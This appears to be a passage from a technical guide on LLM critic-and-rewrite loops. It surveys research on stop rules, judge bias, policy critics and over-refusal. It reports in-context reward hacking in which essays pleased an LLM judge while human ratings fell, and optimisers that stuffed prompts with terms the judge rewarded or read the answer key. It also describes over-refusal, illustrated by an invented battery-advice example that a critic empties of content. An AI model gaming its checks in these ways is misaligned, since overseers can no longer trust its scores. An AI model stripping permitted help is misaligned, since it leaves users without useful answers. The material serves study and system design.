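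Each round also gives the critic another chance to miss a fault, and a single miss ends the loop. Suppose the rewriter can't repair a certain fault, and the critic misses it in 20% of new versions. If the misses are independent, the chance that the fault has passed after n verdicts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 20% after one verdict, 49% after three and 67% after five. Critics tend to repeat their verdicts, which lowers these figures, but a rewriter that makes the faulty sentence vaguer each time raises them.

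### How a loop can end badly

A loop may also never pass an answer. If the shop's critic wrongly objects to the order number every time and the rewriter rightly keeps it, the rounds run out and the gate receives a correct answer marked as a failure. *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulated a conference with LLM reviewers, in which rejected papers were revised and resubmitted. After two cycles the reviewers had accepted every paper written by an LLM, but after five cycles they had still not accepted 5% of the papers written by people. Some of those papers may have been weak, but the difference suggests that the reviewers also objected to something that revision didn't change.

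A loop can also alternate between two versions. For example, the critic flags the answer as too long, so the rewriter drops the order number. The next critique flags the missing order number, and the rewriter puts it back. This is more likely when neither model's prompt includes the earlier rounds.

The loop may return its last version when an earlier one was better. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) had seven models write complete projects, each with code and a short paper, and revise them twice after comments from a grader model. A program checked whether each project ran and produced its paper. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the writer, 17 of 21 projects ran at first and 12 ran at the end. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the number rose from 11 to 20. Always returning the last version would therefore have improved the results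 with DeepSeek but worsened them with Gemini.

### Essays that pleased the judge more than people

Reward hacking means raising a score that stands in for a goal without serving the goal. It is best known from training, where a developer adjusts a model's weights to increase the score. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether it also happens in a critic-and-rewrite loop, where the weights stay fixed and only the text in the prompt changes. They call this in-context reward hacking.

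The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model served as both judge and author, under different prompts. In each of five rounds, the judge gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and the author rewrote the essay. The team ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. The judge and the author each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which made four settings and 92 series of essays per model.

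Twenty-three native English speakers with a background in the humanities then scored the essays under the same rubric. Three of them rated each essay, and nobody saw more than one essay from the same series, so a rater couldn't know that a text was a fifth revision. As a control, the same model scored each essay without any history.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The scores from the judge without history stayed close to the human scores.

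The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when the judge and author were given the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider when both were given three rounds than when both were given one. It was not statistically significant when they were given different numbers of rounds. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores were rising towards the judge's by the end.

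Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. But if the author had found wording that misleads GPT-3.5, it should also have misled the control, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5, so much of the inflation seems to come from the judge's prompt rather than the essays. A simple tendency to score later revisions higher doesn't explain the results either, because the gap shrank even when the judge saw three earlier rounds and the author saw only one. With 23 essays in each setting, the study can't establish the mechanism.

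The experiment shows that a judge inside a loop can report lasting improvement while people see a decline, even without any training. It doesn't establish how common this is. The task was a matter of taste, both models are long out of date, and the experiment didn't include a judge from a different model. The gap between the judge's ratings and people's was smaller with GPT-4, which is encouraging, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

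### Tests on newer models

Alexander's September 2026 experiment is the closest to a retest on current models, though it used LLM graders instead of human raters. The graders saw the project, a report on whether it ran, and a rubric, but no earlier rounds, so they resembled Pan's control more than the judge in the loop. The average score rose by 13 percentage points after the first revision and by another 5 after the second.

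Other graders also found gains, but feedback explains only part of them. When the other models graded the final projects, writers other than Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 78% with feedback and 74% with the same revision time but no feedback. Models also graded their own final projects about 9 points higher than the other graders did, so a loop that uses one model as both writer and grader would reach a passing score earlier than one with an outside grader. When the same grader marked the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 points on average, so a rise of that size in a single project could be chance.

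Two other projects checked whether their reviewers' rising scores reflected real improvement. In *MaRGen* (2025), a system that writes market research reports, the reviewer gave perfect marks for clarity and layout after at most three reviews. Its developers suspected that the reviewer might be biased toward later revisions, so they had an LLM compare versions without being told which round each came from, and it still preferred the later ones. *AppliedScientist* (2026) revised research papers, and its own reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53. The higher figure uses the best revision of each paper, so it would have risen even if the scores only fluctuated, but a second AI reviewer also scored later versions higher. Both checks relied on LLMs, which may share the first reviewer's biases.

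Some loops learn to exploit the judge's scoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote a prompt to raise a judge's score. The judge rewarded certain terms, so the optimiser changed the prompt to make every explanation begin with stock text full of them. This raised the scores without improving the content.

Training makes the problem much worse. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a small model using a judge's verdicts on its answers to school maths problems. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. When the researchers instead rewarded answers that exactly matched the correct ones, the inflation disappeared. A deployed loop puts far less pressure on the model to satisfy the critic, because it doesn't change the model's weights. A company that later trains its generator on drafts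 the critic passed would be applying the same kind of pressure as in the study.

A team shouldn't evaluate its loop with the same critic that the loop uses. Kumar and colleagues scored their rewrites with a program because any errors that a judge shared with the critic would have counted as improvement.

### Earlier scores in the critic's prompt

Telling a critic about earlier failed attempts can also lower its scores. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 texts of fairly good quality. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the passing mark. In one condition, the prompt also stated that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and that an earlier score had been below 4. The earlier score was random and the text never changed, so this information should not have affected an independent judge's score.

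Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 for GPT-4.1, but hardly changed for Llama-3.3-70B. The effect was smallest for code reviews. In a loop, a draft that fails once by mistake would be less likely to pass later, even after a good correction.

The team also used 441 marketing messages that people had checked for compliance with a company's rules. When GPT-4.1 saw an earlier wrong label, it corrected 11% of the errors, compared with 22% when it saw no label. Of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a label, it switched to the wrong verdict on 17 when shown a wrong label.

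A warning to disregard the earlier verdict prevented the loss of accuracy on the compliance messages. It did not help in a test on one summary, where GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63. Kapetanovic and colleagues conclude that the direct safeguard is to leave the earlier verdict out of the prompt.

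Their result was in the opposite direction from Pan's, perhaps because the history given to Pan's judge showed its advice being followed, while the history given to these judges showed only a failing mark. In both cases the history made the score less trustworthy. It is more useful to the rewriter, since a list of earlier complaints helps it avoid undoing a correction. The shop could send that list to the rewriter, give the critic a fresh call with only the question, the passages and the current version, and use ordinary code to detect when a draft returns to an earlier wording.

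### Different tasks over many rounds

*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) tested four models over 12 turns on 50 tasks in each of three domains (scientific ideas, code and mathematics). After the first answer, each turn gave the model only its previous output and a short instruction, without the original task or feedback from a critic. Some instructions were vague, such as "improve it", and others named a goal.

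Code went wrong fastest. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on up to 90% of tasks at the first turn, but pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. Under vague instructions, its programs grew more than fortyfold. The missing task probably explains much of the drop in pass rates, because a program can fail its tests if a rewrite changes the name or format that the tests expect.

The improvements in ideas depended on the instruction. Asking for more novelty raised originality in the early turns but lowered feasibility later. Asking for practicality brought Claude's ideas close to full marks for clarity and feasibility by turn 8. Llama-3.1-8B mostly repeated itself. By turn 12, fewer than 9% of its phrases were new, although its text had grown to as much as 16 times its original length.

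Accuracy in mathematics improved mostly in the later turns. Averaged over all instructions, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. The instruction to explain each step in more detail led to the highest accuracy, with Llama ending at 82% and Claude at 76%. It would be surprising if a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B really solved four fifths of these hard olympiad problems. A Gemini model marked the answers and received the reference solution and all 12 turns in one request, so lenient marking may account for part of the rise.

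*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) also reports late gains in mathematics. Small models kept correcting wrong answers through four levels of refinement and turned few correct ones wrong. Their first answers were often wrong, so the loop had many errors to fix. In one test, adding an explicit critic raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 55.6% to 58.0%.

An early test of Self-Refine had the opposite result. In *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2023) ran it for two rounds on multiple-choice questions, without an answer key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

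| Model and questions | First answer | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, reasoning | 42.4 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA, reasoning | 26.1 | 11.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, reasoning | 24.9 | 22.6 | 23.0 |
| Flan-T5, social bias | 76.6 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| LLaMA, social bias | 24.7 | 23.1 | 12.4 |
| GPT-NeoX, social bias | 26.0 | 34.4 | 32.4 |

Wang and Li found that the critic could rarely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the loop kept changing correct answers. The prompt may have made this worse, because in the example they print, the critic has to explain why the answer is wrong and has no way to approve it. These models were weak even in 2023, so the size of the losses is only of historical interest, but a critic that can't approve an answer would still lead the loop to change correct ones today.

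### Comparing stop rules

The table sets out what each common rule can and can't do.

| Stop rule | Failure it prevents | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | A loop that never ends | Needless rounds on good drafts, and release of a draft the critic has just faulted |
| Score above a threshold | Further rewriting of a draft that already scores well | False passes, and good drafts that never reach the threshold |
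| No new faults, or no further change | Endless repetition of the same complaint | A wrong answer that has stopped changing |
| An outside check passes | False passes on anything the check covers | Faults that the check doesn't cover |
| Keep the best version seen | A late rewrite replacing a better draft | The wrong choice, if the scores are wrong |
| A model trained to decide when to refine | Needless revisions | Errors the model can't recognise |

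*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared several of these rules on the same drafts. For each of 60 questions that required facts from several passages, a small Llama model wrote and revised an answer through six rounds. The program then calculated where each rule would have stopped. The same model also scored the drafts from 0 to 1.

| Stop rule | Average versions written | Final score |
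|---|---|---|
| Always six | 6.0 | 0.670 |
| The critic approves | 6.0 | 0.670 |
| The text stops changing | 3.9 | 0.666 |
| Always three | 3.0 | 0.671 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | 0.700 |
| The best-scoring version, chosen afterwards | 2.7 | 0.785 |

The critic never approved a draft early enough to save a round. Its reply had to begin with the word "APPROVED", so formatting errors may explain some of the missing approvals. A team would notice this problem only by counting how often its loop reaches the maximum number of rounds. The first draft did at least as well as any later version that a practical rule chose. Short factual answers leave little to improve, and Shrivastava cautions that longer texts might benefit more.

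The last row probably overstates how much better the best version usually was, because the same judge picked that version and supplied its score. If six drafts were equally good and their scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.09, the highest score would be about 0.115 above the average, which is the whole gap between the first and last rows.

Shrivastava compared the embeddings of successive drafts to detect when a text had stopped changing, and ended the loop after two very small changes in a row. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that scientific abstracts settle quickly under repeated refinement, with small fluctuations remaining, and proposes a similar rule. The rule doesn't check accuracy, so a wrong figure such as "30 days" can be as stable as the correct "14 days". It can also miss a text that alternates between two sufficiently different versions,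 so the program should compare each draft with all earlier ones.

A threshold works better when the score comes from outside the model. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, had three models revise programs over ten rounds to run faster and use less memory. A program that failed its tests scored 0, and one that passed could score up to 1 depending on those two measures. The loop kept the best version so far, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds.

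Their rule is to stop when

value of a full point of quality × expected gain from another round ≤ cost of a round

If a full point is worth 10 cents and a round costs 1 cent, the loop should continue only while another round would add more than 0.1 to the best score on average. The expected gain shrinks as the best score rises, and the best score never falls, so once a round isn't worth its cost, no later round is either. The loop can therefore stop when the best score reaches a threshold that is the same in every round. On 50 new tasks, this rule balanced quality and cost better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, for all three models and all four values per point that the team tried.

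Keeping the best version is safe there because the tests determine which version is best. The same rule could fail with a critic's scores. In the essay experiment, it would have favoured late essays that the judge overrated. A threshold also needs testing on enough examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to tune it and 51.9% on the full set.

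Outside checks can be unreliable if the rewriter can access them. In the same paper's experiments, some optimisers found and read the answer key. Their reported scores were 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for runs that didn't cheat. The shop's rewriter can't do this because it has no tools, but an agent that can open files might.

### Training a model to decide when to refine

A model can also learn when a revision is worth making. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Proactive Self-Refinement, a method in which the model revises parts of its reasoning while it is still writing the draft. Training rewards the model according to whether the revisions helped.

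For each question, the team also sampled several answers without refinement and averaged their accuracy. An answer with refinement earned 1 point if it was clearly more accurate than that average and lost 1 point if it was clearly less accurate. If there was little difference, it lost half a point, which penalized needless changes. An LLM judged accuracy by comparing answers with a reference answer, which guards against the kind of inflation found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*.

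Training raised Qwen3-8B's average score across ten benchmarks from 60.9 to 69.1 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 55.9 to 61.7. Two benchmarks account for most of Qwen2.5-7B's gain, and the other eight rose by only 1.4 points on average. Its overall average was only 56.2 when training rewarded every refinement regardless of its effect, instead of penalizing needless changes. Prompting the untrained Qwen2.5-7B to refine as it wrote lowered its average to 40.2.

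Han and colleagues also report that the trained model corrected 235 of the 267 answers the original model got wrong and left nearly all the correct ones unchanged. This 88% fix rate is hard to reconcile with gains of 6 to 8 points on the benchmarks, so the sample was probably not typical.

The method removes the separate critic call and its stop rule, but it requires access to the model's weights. The decision to refine still depends on which errors the model can recognise. Ordinary Self-Refine with an answer key averaged 72.8 on Qwen3-8B, 3.7 points above the trained model.

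## Policy critics, over-refusal and empty answers

So far the shop's critic has compared drafts with help pages. A policy critic compares them with written rules about what an answer may contain, such as a ban on dangerous instructions. Its false alarms are harder to notice than a factual critic's. Someone can check a factual critic's objection to "14 days" by looking up the passage. But when a policy critic wrongly objects to an answer, the rewriter usually produces a polite, cautious one that breaks no rule, so a review that looks only for violations will pass it.

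Suppose a customer writes to a shop, "The battery in my headphones has swollen. How do I stop it blowing up?" The pipeline drafts advice to stop charging the headphones, avoid pressing or piercing the battery, keep it away from anything flammable, and take it to a battery recycling point. The shop has instructed its critic to report anything that could lead to harm, and its rewriter to remove whatever the critic reports.

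| Round | Critic's complaint | Answer after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The warning about piercing the battery tells readers how to start a fire. | Stop charging the headphones, keep them away from anything that burns and take them to a recycling point. |
| 2 | The customer could get hurt while carrying a damaged battery. | Stop charging the headphones and keep them away from anything that burns. |
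| 3 | The answer gives safety advice without knowing the type of battery. | Damaged batteries can be dangerous. Please contact a qualified professional. |

The example is invented, but each complaint follows from the critic's instruction, since almost any practical advice could lead to harm somehow. The instruction doesn't tell the critic to consider what the customer loses when the rewriter deletes a sentence, so later rounds won't restore the warning about piercing. The last version passes because it contains almost nothing to object to, but it leaves the customer less safe than the draft did.

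Over-refusal includes both refusing an acceptable request and emptying the answer of content. A long policy makes it more likely. If a critic checks 12 rules, wrongly reports a breach of each in 2% of acceptable drafts, and makes these errors independently, it will send 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, of acceptable drafts to the rewriter. Real violations are rare in most services, so false alarms can outnumber justified complaints, as in the earlier example of rare faults.

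### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, introduced critique and revision against a list of written principles. The team, at Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without having people label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which complied with many harmful requests, and used it as follows:

1. The model answered a red-teaming prompt, meaning one written to provoke a harmful answer.
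2. A program drew one of 16 principles at random, and the model critiqued its own answer under that principle.
3. The model rewrote the answer in response to the critique.
4. The program repeated the critique and rewrite until it had four revisions.

In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The critique is that this invades the neighbour's privacy, and the revised answer advises against accessing the wifi.

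The critique request in this example assumes that the answer is harmful: "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful". The revision request then tells the model to remove all harmful content. That assumption was reasonable for a compliant model answering provocative prompts, but it would be wrong for most answers in a support chat.

Bai and colleagues used the loop to make training data, not to screen live answers. They sampled four revisions for each of 182,831 prompts, about 731,000 in all, and trained a new model on them. To keep that model useful, they also trained it on uncritiqued answers to 135,296 helpfulness prompts. A company that applies the same loop to live answers has no such data to offset the effects of the critique, and it runs the critique on ordinary requests too.

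The team scored the revisions with models trained on human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while scores for pure helpfulness fell. Some of that fall was intended, because refusing to help someone break into a network is less helpful to the person who asked. The team warned that such scores become less reliable at high values. When they read samples, they found that the first revision removed most of the harm and the benefit of later ones was less obvious.

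They also tested whether the critique was necessary. Small models produced less harmful revisions with a critique than without one, but for large models the critique made no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the instruction to remove harmful content. The team kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

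Bai and colleagues found, however, that the revised answers engaged with sensitive subjects and were rarely evasive. Their earlier assistant had often given stock replies such as "I can't answer that" because raters rewarded them, and this was one of the problems they had set out to fix. After a further stage of training, the final model was almost never evasive. Too much of that training made models harsh, or led them to add stock reassurance that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

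This is good evidence that critique under a policy doesn't have to produce empty answers. But it comes mainly from reading replies to provocative prompts, where a thoughtful objection is often the best answer, so it doesn't show what four rounds would do to the battery advice.

### Policy loops for live answers

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) applies the idea while a system is running. (The similarly named *ReFlect* is a different work, on checking inside a chain of reasoning.) The model writes a draft with all the principles in its prompt, then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. It writes a critique and a revision only if a score is below 3. The team added this threshold to save computation and to protect drafts that already followed the principles.

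The experiment tested three models on two sets of 500 red-teaming prompts, each with its own list of principles. The table gives the percentage of principle checks that a GPT-4.1 judge marked as violations.

| Model | 12 principles, draft | 12 principles, final | 10 principles, draft | 10 principles, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
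| Mistral 7B | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

Many of these principles were deliberately unusual, and one required a historical parallel from a non-Western context. The gains therefore show better compliance with house rules, and only partly better safety.

Some of the rules also asked for more content, which a rewriter can satisfy by adding text, with less need to delete. In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun for protection. The draft explains the legal options but scores 2 on considering different perspectives. The revision keeps the practical information and adds a paragraph on how attitudes to guns differ.

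Results in the same paper suggest that needless revision can cause violations. GPT-4.1 mini already followed the principles of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness well, and 0.27% of checks on its drafts found violations. The rate was 0.20% with *Reflect* and 0.53% with an adaptation of Self-Refine that revised far more. If the judge checked 500 answers on all three principles, these rates correspond to 4, 3 and 8 violations. These counts are too small to prove much, but the increase with Self-Refine is consistent with the fact that when most drafts are already good, revision has many more chances to damage a good answer than to fix a bad one.

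*Reflect* used 3.7 times as many tokens as a single answer when given those three principles, and 5.0 times as many when given the 12 unusual ones, which triggered more revisions. The Self-Refine adaptation used 58 and 28 times as many, respectively. *Reflect* left accuracy on GSM8K unchanged and lowered it by less than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Neither benchmark contains many questions that a policy critic would flag.

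A follow-up, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained five models to write a draft, a critique and a final answer in one call. It replaced the scores with an explicit decision to keep or revise the draft. The trained models still revised more than 90% of the time on test prompts that were partly chosen to provoke them. Prompted *Reflect* revised between 21% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. The training data may explain the trained models' high rate, because the team had discarded some of the "keep" examples so that two thirds of the remaining examples were revisions.

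These frequent revisions did not lead to more refusals. The table counts refusals across all models and test sets. A blunt refusal gives neither an explanation nor an alternative.

| Method | Refusals | Blunt | Offered an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in the prompt, no revision | 3,224 | 18.1% | 66.4% |
| Prompted *Reflect* | 3,175 | 14.3% | 72.5% |
| Trained model | 3,179 | 7.5% | 91.1% |

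The refusals became more informative, but the refusal count includes both justified and unjustified refusals, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. The trained models averaged 2,148 tokens per prompt, compared with 3,487 for prompted *Reflect* and 961 for a single answer. Their final answers were about twice as long as those from prompted *Reflect*. In a small test, people judged the trained model better at following the principles in 75% of comparisons with prompted *Reflect*, so the extra length was evidently not all padding.

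In *Statutory AI*, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026) used articles of the French Penal Code as the critic's principles. A classifier assigns each request to one of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination, and the critic receives the articles for that theme. The critic is told to check whether the answer could "potentially lead to a violation of any of these articles, even minimally". The rewriter must then remove anything that could encourage harm, even indirectly or in fiction. In early trials, the revised answers could seem overly strict and almost rude, so the team added an instruction to show empathy.

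The team compared one round of this method with four rounds of Constitutional AI's critique and revision on 1,000 adversarial prompts. GPT-5 judged the answers.

| Model | Harmful before | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI | Seconds per prompt, Constitutional AI | Seconds per prompt, Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% | 101 | 44 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% | 71 | 32 |
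| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% | 151 | 48 |

The reduction in harm is large, and a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also rated Statutory AI safer for all three models. The comparison somewhat favoured Statutory AI, because the sample contained only prompts that fit one of its five themes. Statutory AI saved time only because it ran one round instead of four, since a single round took longer than one of Constitutional AI.

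The results show much less about usefulness. The judges also scored each revised answer 0 or 1, and were supposed to mark down any that had become purely evasive. But in every comparison, the percentage of answers that scored 1 and the percentage still harmful add up to exactly 100. The total would have been lower if the judges had marked down any harmless answer for being evasive. Either the loop never produced an evasive answer in thousands of attempts, or the judges in effect scored only harm. The loop also rewrote every answer, including the 37.7% of Gemini's originals that GPT-5 had considered harmless.

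### Measuring over-refusal

A test of over-refusal needs acceptable requests that look dangerous. XSTest, a benchmark from 2024, contains safe questions worded like harmful ones, along with harmful questions for contrast. "How do I blow up a balloon?" is a typical example of a safe one. OR-Bench, from 2025, is a larger collection with a particularly hard subset. The over-refusal rate is

harmless requests refused / all harmless requests

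A team has to report the over-refusal rate with the share of harmful requests the system correctly refuses, because a system that answers everything would have a rate of zero.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether safety checkers give stable verdicts when their prompt contains retrieved text. The study compared three versions of Llama Guard, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, and two gpt-oss models prompted to do the same job. Each output checker judged the same answer twice, once with the user's question alone and once with five harmless Wikipedia passages added to the question.

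The passages changed 8.4% of verdicts on answers to harmful requests, ranging from 5% to 15% across the checkers. The researchers examined 150 of these changed verdicts by hand and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. They also tested 1,569 safe questions from XSTest and OR-Bench. Of 50 changed verdicts on answers to these questions, 62% had gone from right to wrong, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to three quarters.

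The effect was different for input checkers, which judge only the question. On safe questions, about two thirds of their changed verdicts were corrections, so the passages reduced false alarms. On harmful questions, most of the changed verdicts were new failures to flag the question. She et al. suggest that encyclopedic text may make these checkers more likely to return a verdict of "safe", whatever the question.

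One passage was enough to change many verdicts, and adding more had little further effect. More reasoning reduced the rate of changed verdicts by about 1.5 percentage points for the one output checker tested this way. An instruction to ignore the passages reduced the rate for all five checkers but didn't solve the problem.

This complicates the earlier advice to show the critic the shop's sources. A critic needs the help pages to check the returns period, but not to decide whether advice about a battery is dangerous. The shop could run the factual and general safety checks in separate calls and leave the help pages out of the safety check. The factual critic would also check rules that depend on the help pages, such as a ban on promising refunds the shop doesn't offer.

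### Answers that refuse without saying so

The last answer about the battery contains no refusal. A program that searches for "I can't help with that" would count it as an answer, and a judge that looks only for refusals might too.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) presents a scheme for classifying refusals that separates explicit from implicit non-compliance. An explicit refusal contains words that reject the requested action. Without such words, a refusal is implicit, and the reader may have to infer it. An answer that delivers a recognisable part of the task counts as partial compliance. By this standard, the battery answer was still partial compliance after the second round and became an implicit refusal after the third.

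*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a refusal count can leave out. A judge measured how often three small models refused questions from OR-Bench, and how often their answers were both safe and helpful. The paper also tests a method that suppresses the internal signal associated with refusal. The last column gives the remaining share of responses, which were neither refusals nor both safe and helpful.

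| Model on harmless OR-Bench questions | Refused | Safe and helpful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 59% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusal suppressed | 0% | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26% | 49% | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 37% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal suppressed | 0% | 61% | 39% |

Llama rarely refused, but more than a third of its responses were neither refusals nor safe, helpful answers. Suppressing its refusals did not make more of its responses useful. Suppressing Qwen3-4B's refusals eliminated them on 55% of the questions but raised the share of safe, helpful answers by only 24 percentage points. Responses that neither refuse nor help safely can be hedged, unsafe or irrelevant, and the 256-token limit may have cut some short. A team would have to read a sample of them to know which problem it has.

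In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) count partial refusals and overly cautious answers as false refusals, and call them "pseudo-compliance". They gave their judge separate instructions for recognising these answers, and its labels agreed well with human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.81). The shop could apply the same definition to its own logs by checking whether the customer could act on each answer.

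### Judging the answer as well as the request

A critic that reacts to the words "blowing up" in a user's question is judging the question instead of the answer. Li and Zhan (2026) argue in *Safe Responses Matter* that this is the main cause of over-refusal, because a model can respond safely even to a harmful request by declining or giving a warning. Their checker, OutGuard, reads the numbers a model computes internally while generating an answer and estimates whether the answer itself is harmful.

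One test used XSTest questions with matching generated pictures on models that accept images and text. OutGuard had the lowest over-refusal rates, but systems using it still refused 58% of the harmless questions with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen. With the other checkers, the rates ranged from 71% to 100% for LLaVA and from 78% to 100% for Qwen.

Examining the output is not enough by itself. ProGuard, one of the other checkers, also examined the finished answer, and its rate was 78% with both models. The labels used in training may matter as much as what the checker examines. When Li and Zhan retrained an existing checker, LoD, with labels for whether the answer was harmful, the share of safe cases it blocked on LLaVA's main test set fell from 63% to 11%, but the share of harmful answers it missed rose from 0.3% to 9.5%. The retraining data resembled the test set, which probably accounts for some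 of the gain. On XSTest, retraining lowered LoD's rate for LLaVA from 88% to 71% but left it at 100% for Qwen.

A company that rents a model usually can't read the model's internal states, but it can show a critic the finished answer and ask what harm the answer makes possible. For the battery question, the critic would have to explain how advice against piercing a battery helps someone start a fire they couldn't have started without it.

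### Scoring usefulness in the same critique

If the critic also scores usefulness, deleting useful content can lower the score. *Reflect* can score usefulness by treating helpfulness as one of its principles. When it used honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness as principles, its answers to 500 red-teaming prompts averaged 4.80 out of 5 for helpfulness and 4.95 for harmlessness. However, an LLM judge gave these high scores, and the prompts were provocative. A builder needs to compare the draft with the rewrite on harmless questions.

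The gate could release only answers that meet the safety threshold and choose the most useful of them. It should not simply average the two scores, because a very helpful set of dangerous instructions could then pass. In the battery example, the gate would release the original draft instead of the three emptier versions unless the critic scored that draft as unsafe.

The critic can also name the rule, the words that break it and the likely harm. Kim and Kim's training experiments indirectly support being this specific. They trained models on explanations of why a harmful request deserved refusal. Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 80% of the safe XSTest questions when the explanations named the requested action, compared with 66% when they referred only to "such a request". The version trained on the more specific explanations also complied with slightly more harmful requests, 4% compared with 3%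 on one test and 5% compared with 2% on another.

### Partial answers in place of refusals

OpenAI's work on safe completions (2025) trains a model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, rather than to sort requests into ones it should answer and ones it should refuse. This is most useful for dual-use requests, where the same information can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The model can explain a principle or a precaution while leaving out the details that would make harm easier.

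A rewriter could have the same goal, but its partial answers may be too general to use. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, defines partial compliance as general information that a user can't act on, with no words of refusal, and treats it as a form of refusal. Such an answer may be right for a request to build a weapon, but for the swollen battery it is the failure in the third row of the table. The critic therefore has to decide which details are dangerous before the rewriter removes any, and a rewrite that keeps only general information needs a reason for every omission.

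The wording of training examples can also make a model refuse more often. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 safety examples along with ordinary instructions. When the safety examples opened with a stock refusal followed by an explanation, the model fully answered 39% of the safe XSTest questions. When they contained only the explanation, it answered 71%. Removing the refusal left compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test and raised it from 2% to 6% on another. When "Thank you for asking!" replaced the refusal, the model fully answered 44% of the safe questions, so a fixed opening seems to cause much of the drop in full answers even when it is unrelated to safety.

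The effect also appeared without training. When the researchers put example answers in the prompt, removing the stock refusal from them raised the share of safe XSTest questions that Llama fully answered from 52% to 81%. The researchers used base models, which had not been trained as assistants, so the effect may be smaller in a commercial model. A builder can easily test this by deleting the stock refusals from the examples in a rewriter's prompt.

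### Regenerating only some answers

Chang and colleagues designed RISA to change an answer only when there is strong evidence that the model wrongly refused or wrongly complied. Fixed rules and a small classifier estimate whether the request is harmful, and the gate compares the estimate with what the model did:

- If the model refused a request that appears harmless, it tries again with safety guidance in its prompt.
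- If the model answered a request that appears harmful, the gate substitutes a fixed refusal.
- If the evidence is weak or agrees with the model's decision, the gate keeps the first answer.

The table gives refusal rates before and after, in percent. HarmBench contains harmful requests, so a higher rate is better there. The other two columns cover harmless requests.

| Model | HarmBench | OR-Bench | XSTest, safe questions |
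|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68 → 90 | 26 → 24 | 12 → 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67 → 98 | 4 → 8 | 4 → 14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77 → 95 | 55 → 46 | 7 → 13 |

RISA reliably increased refusals of harmful requests, but its effect on over-refusal was mixed. On harmless requests, the only statistically significant changes were Qwen3-4B's improvement on OR-Bench and Llama's decline on XSTest.

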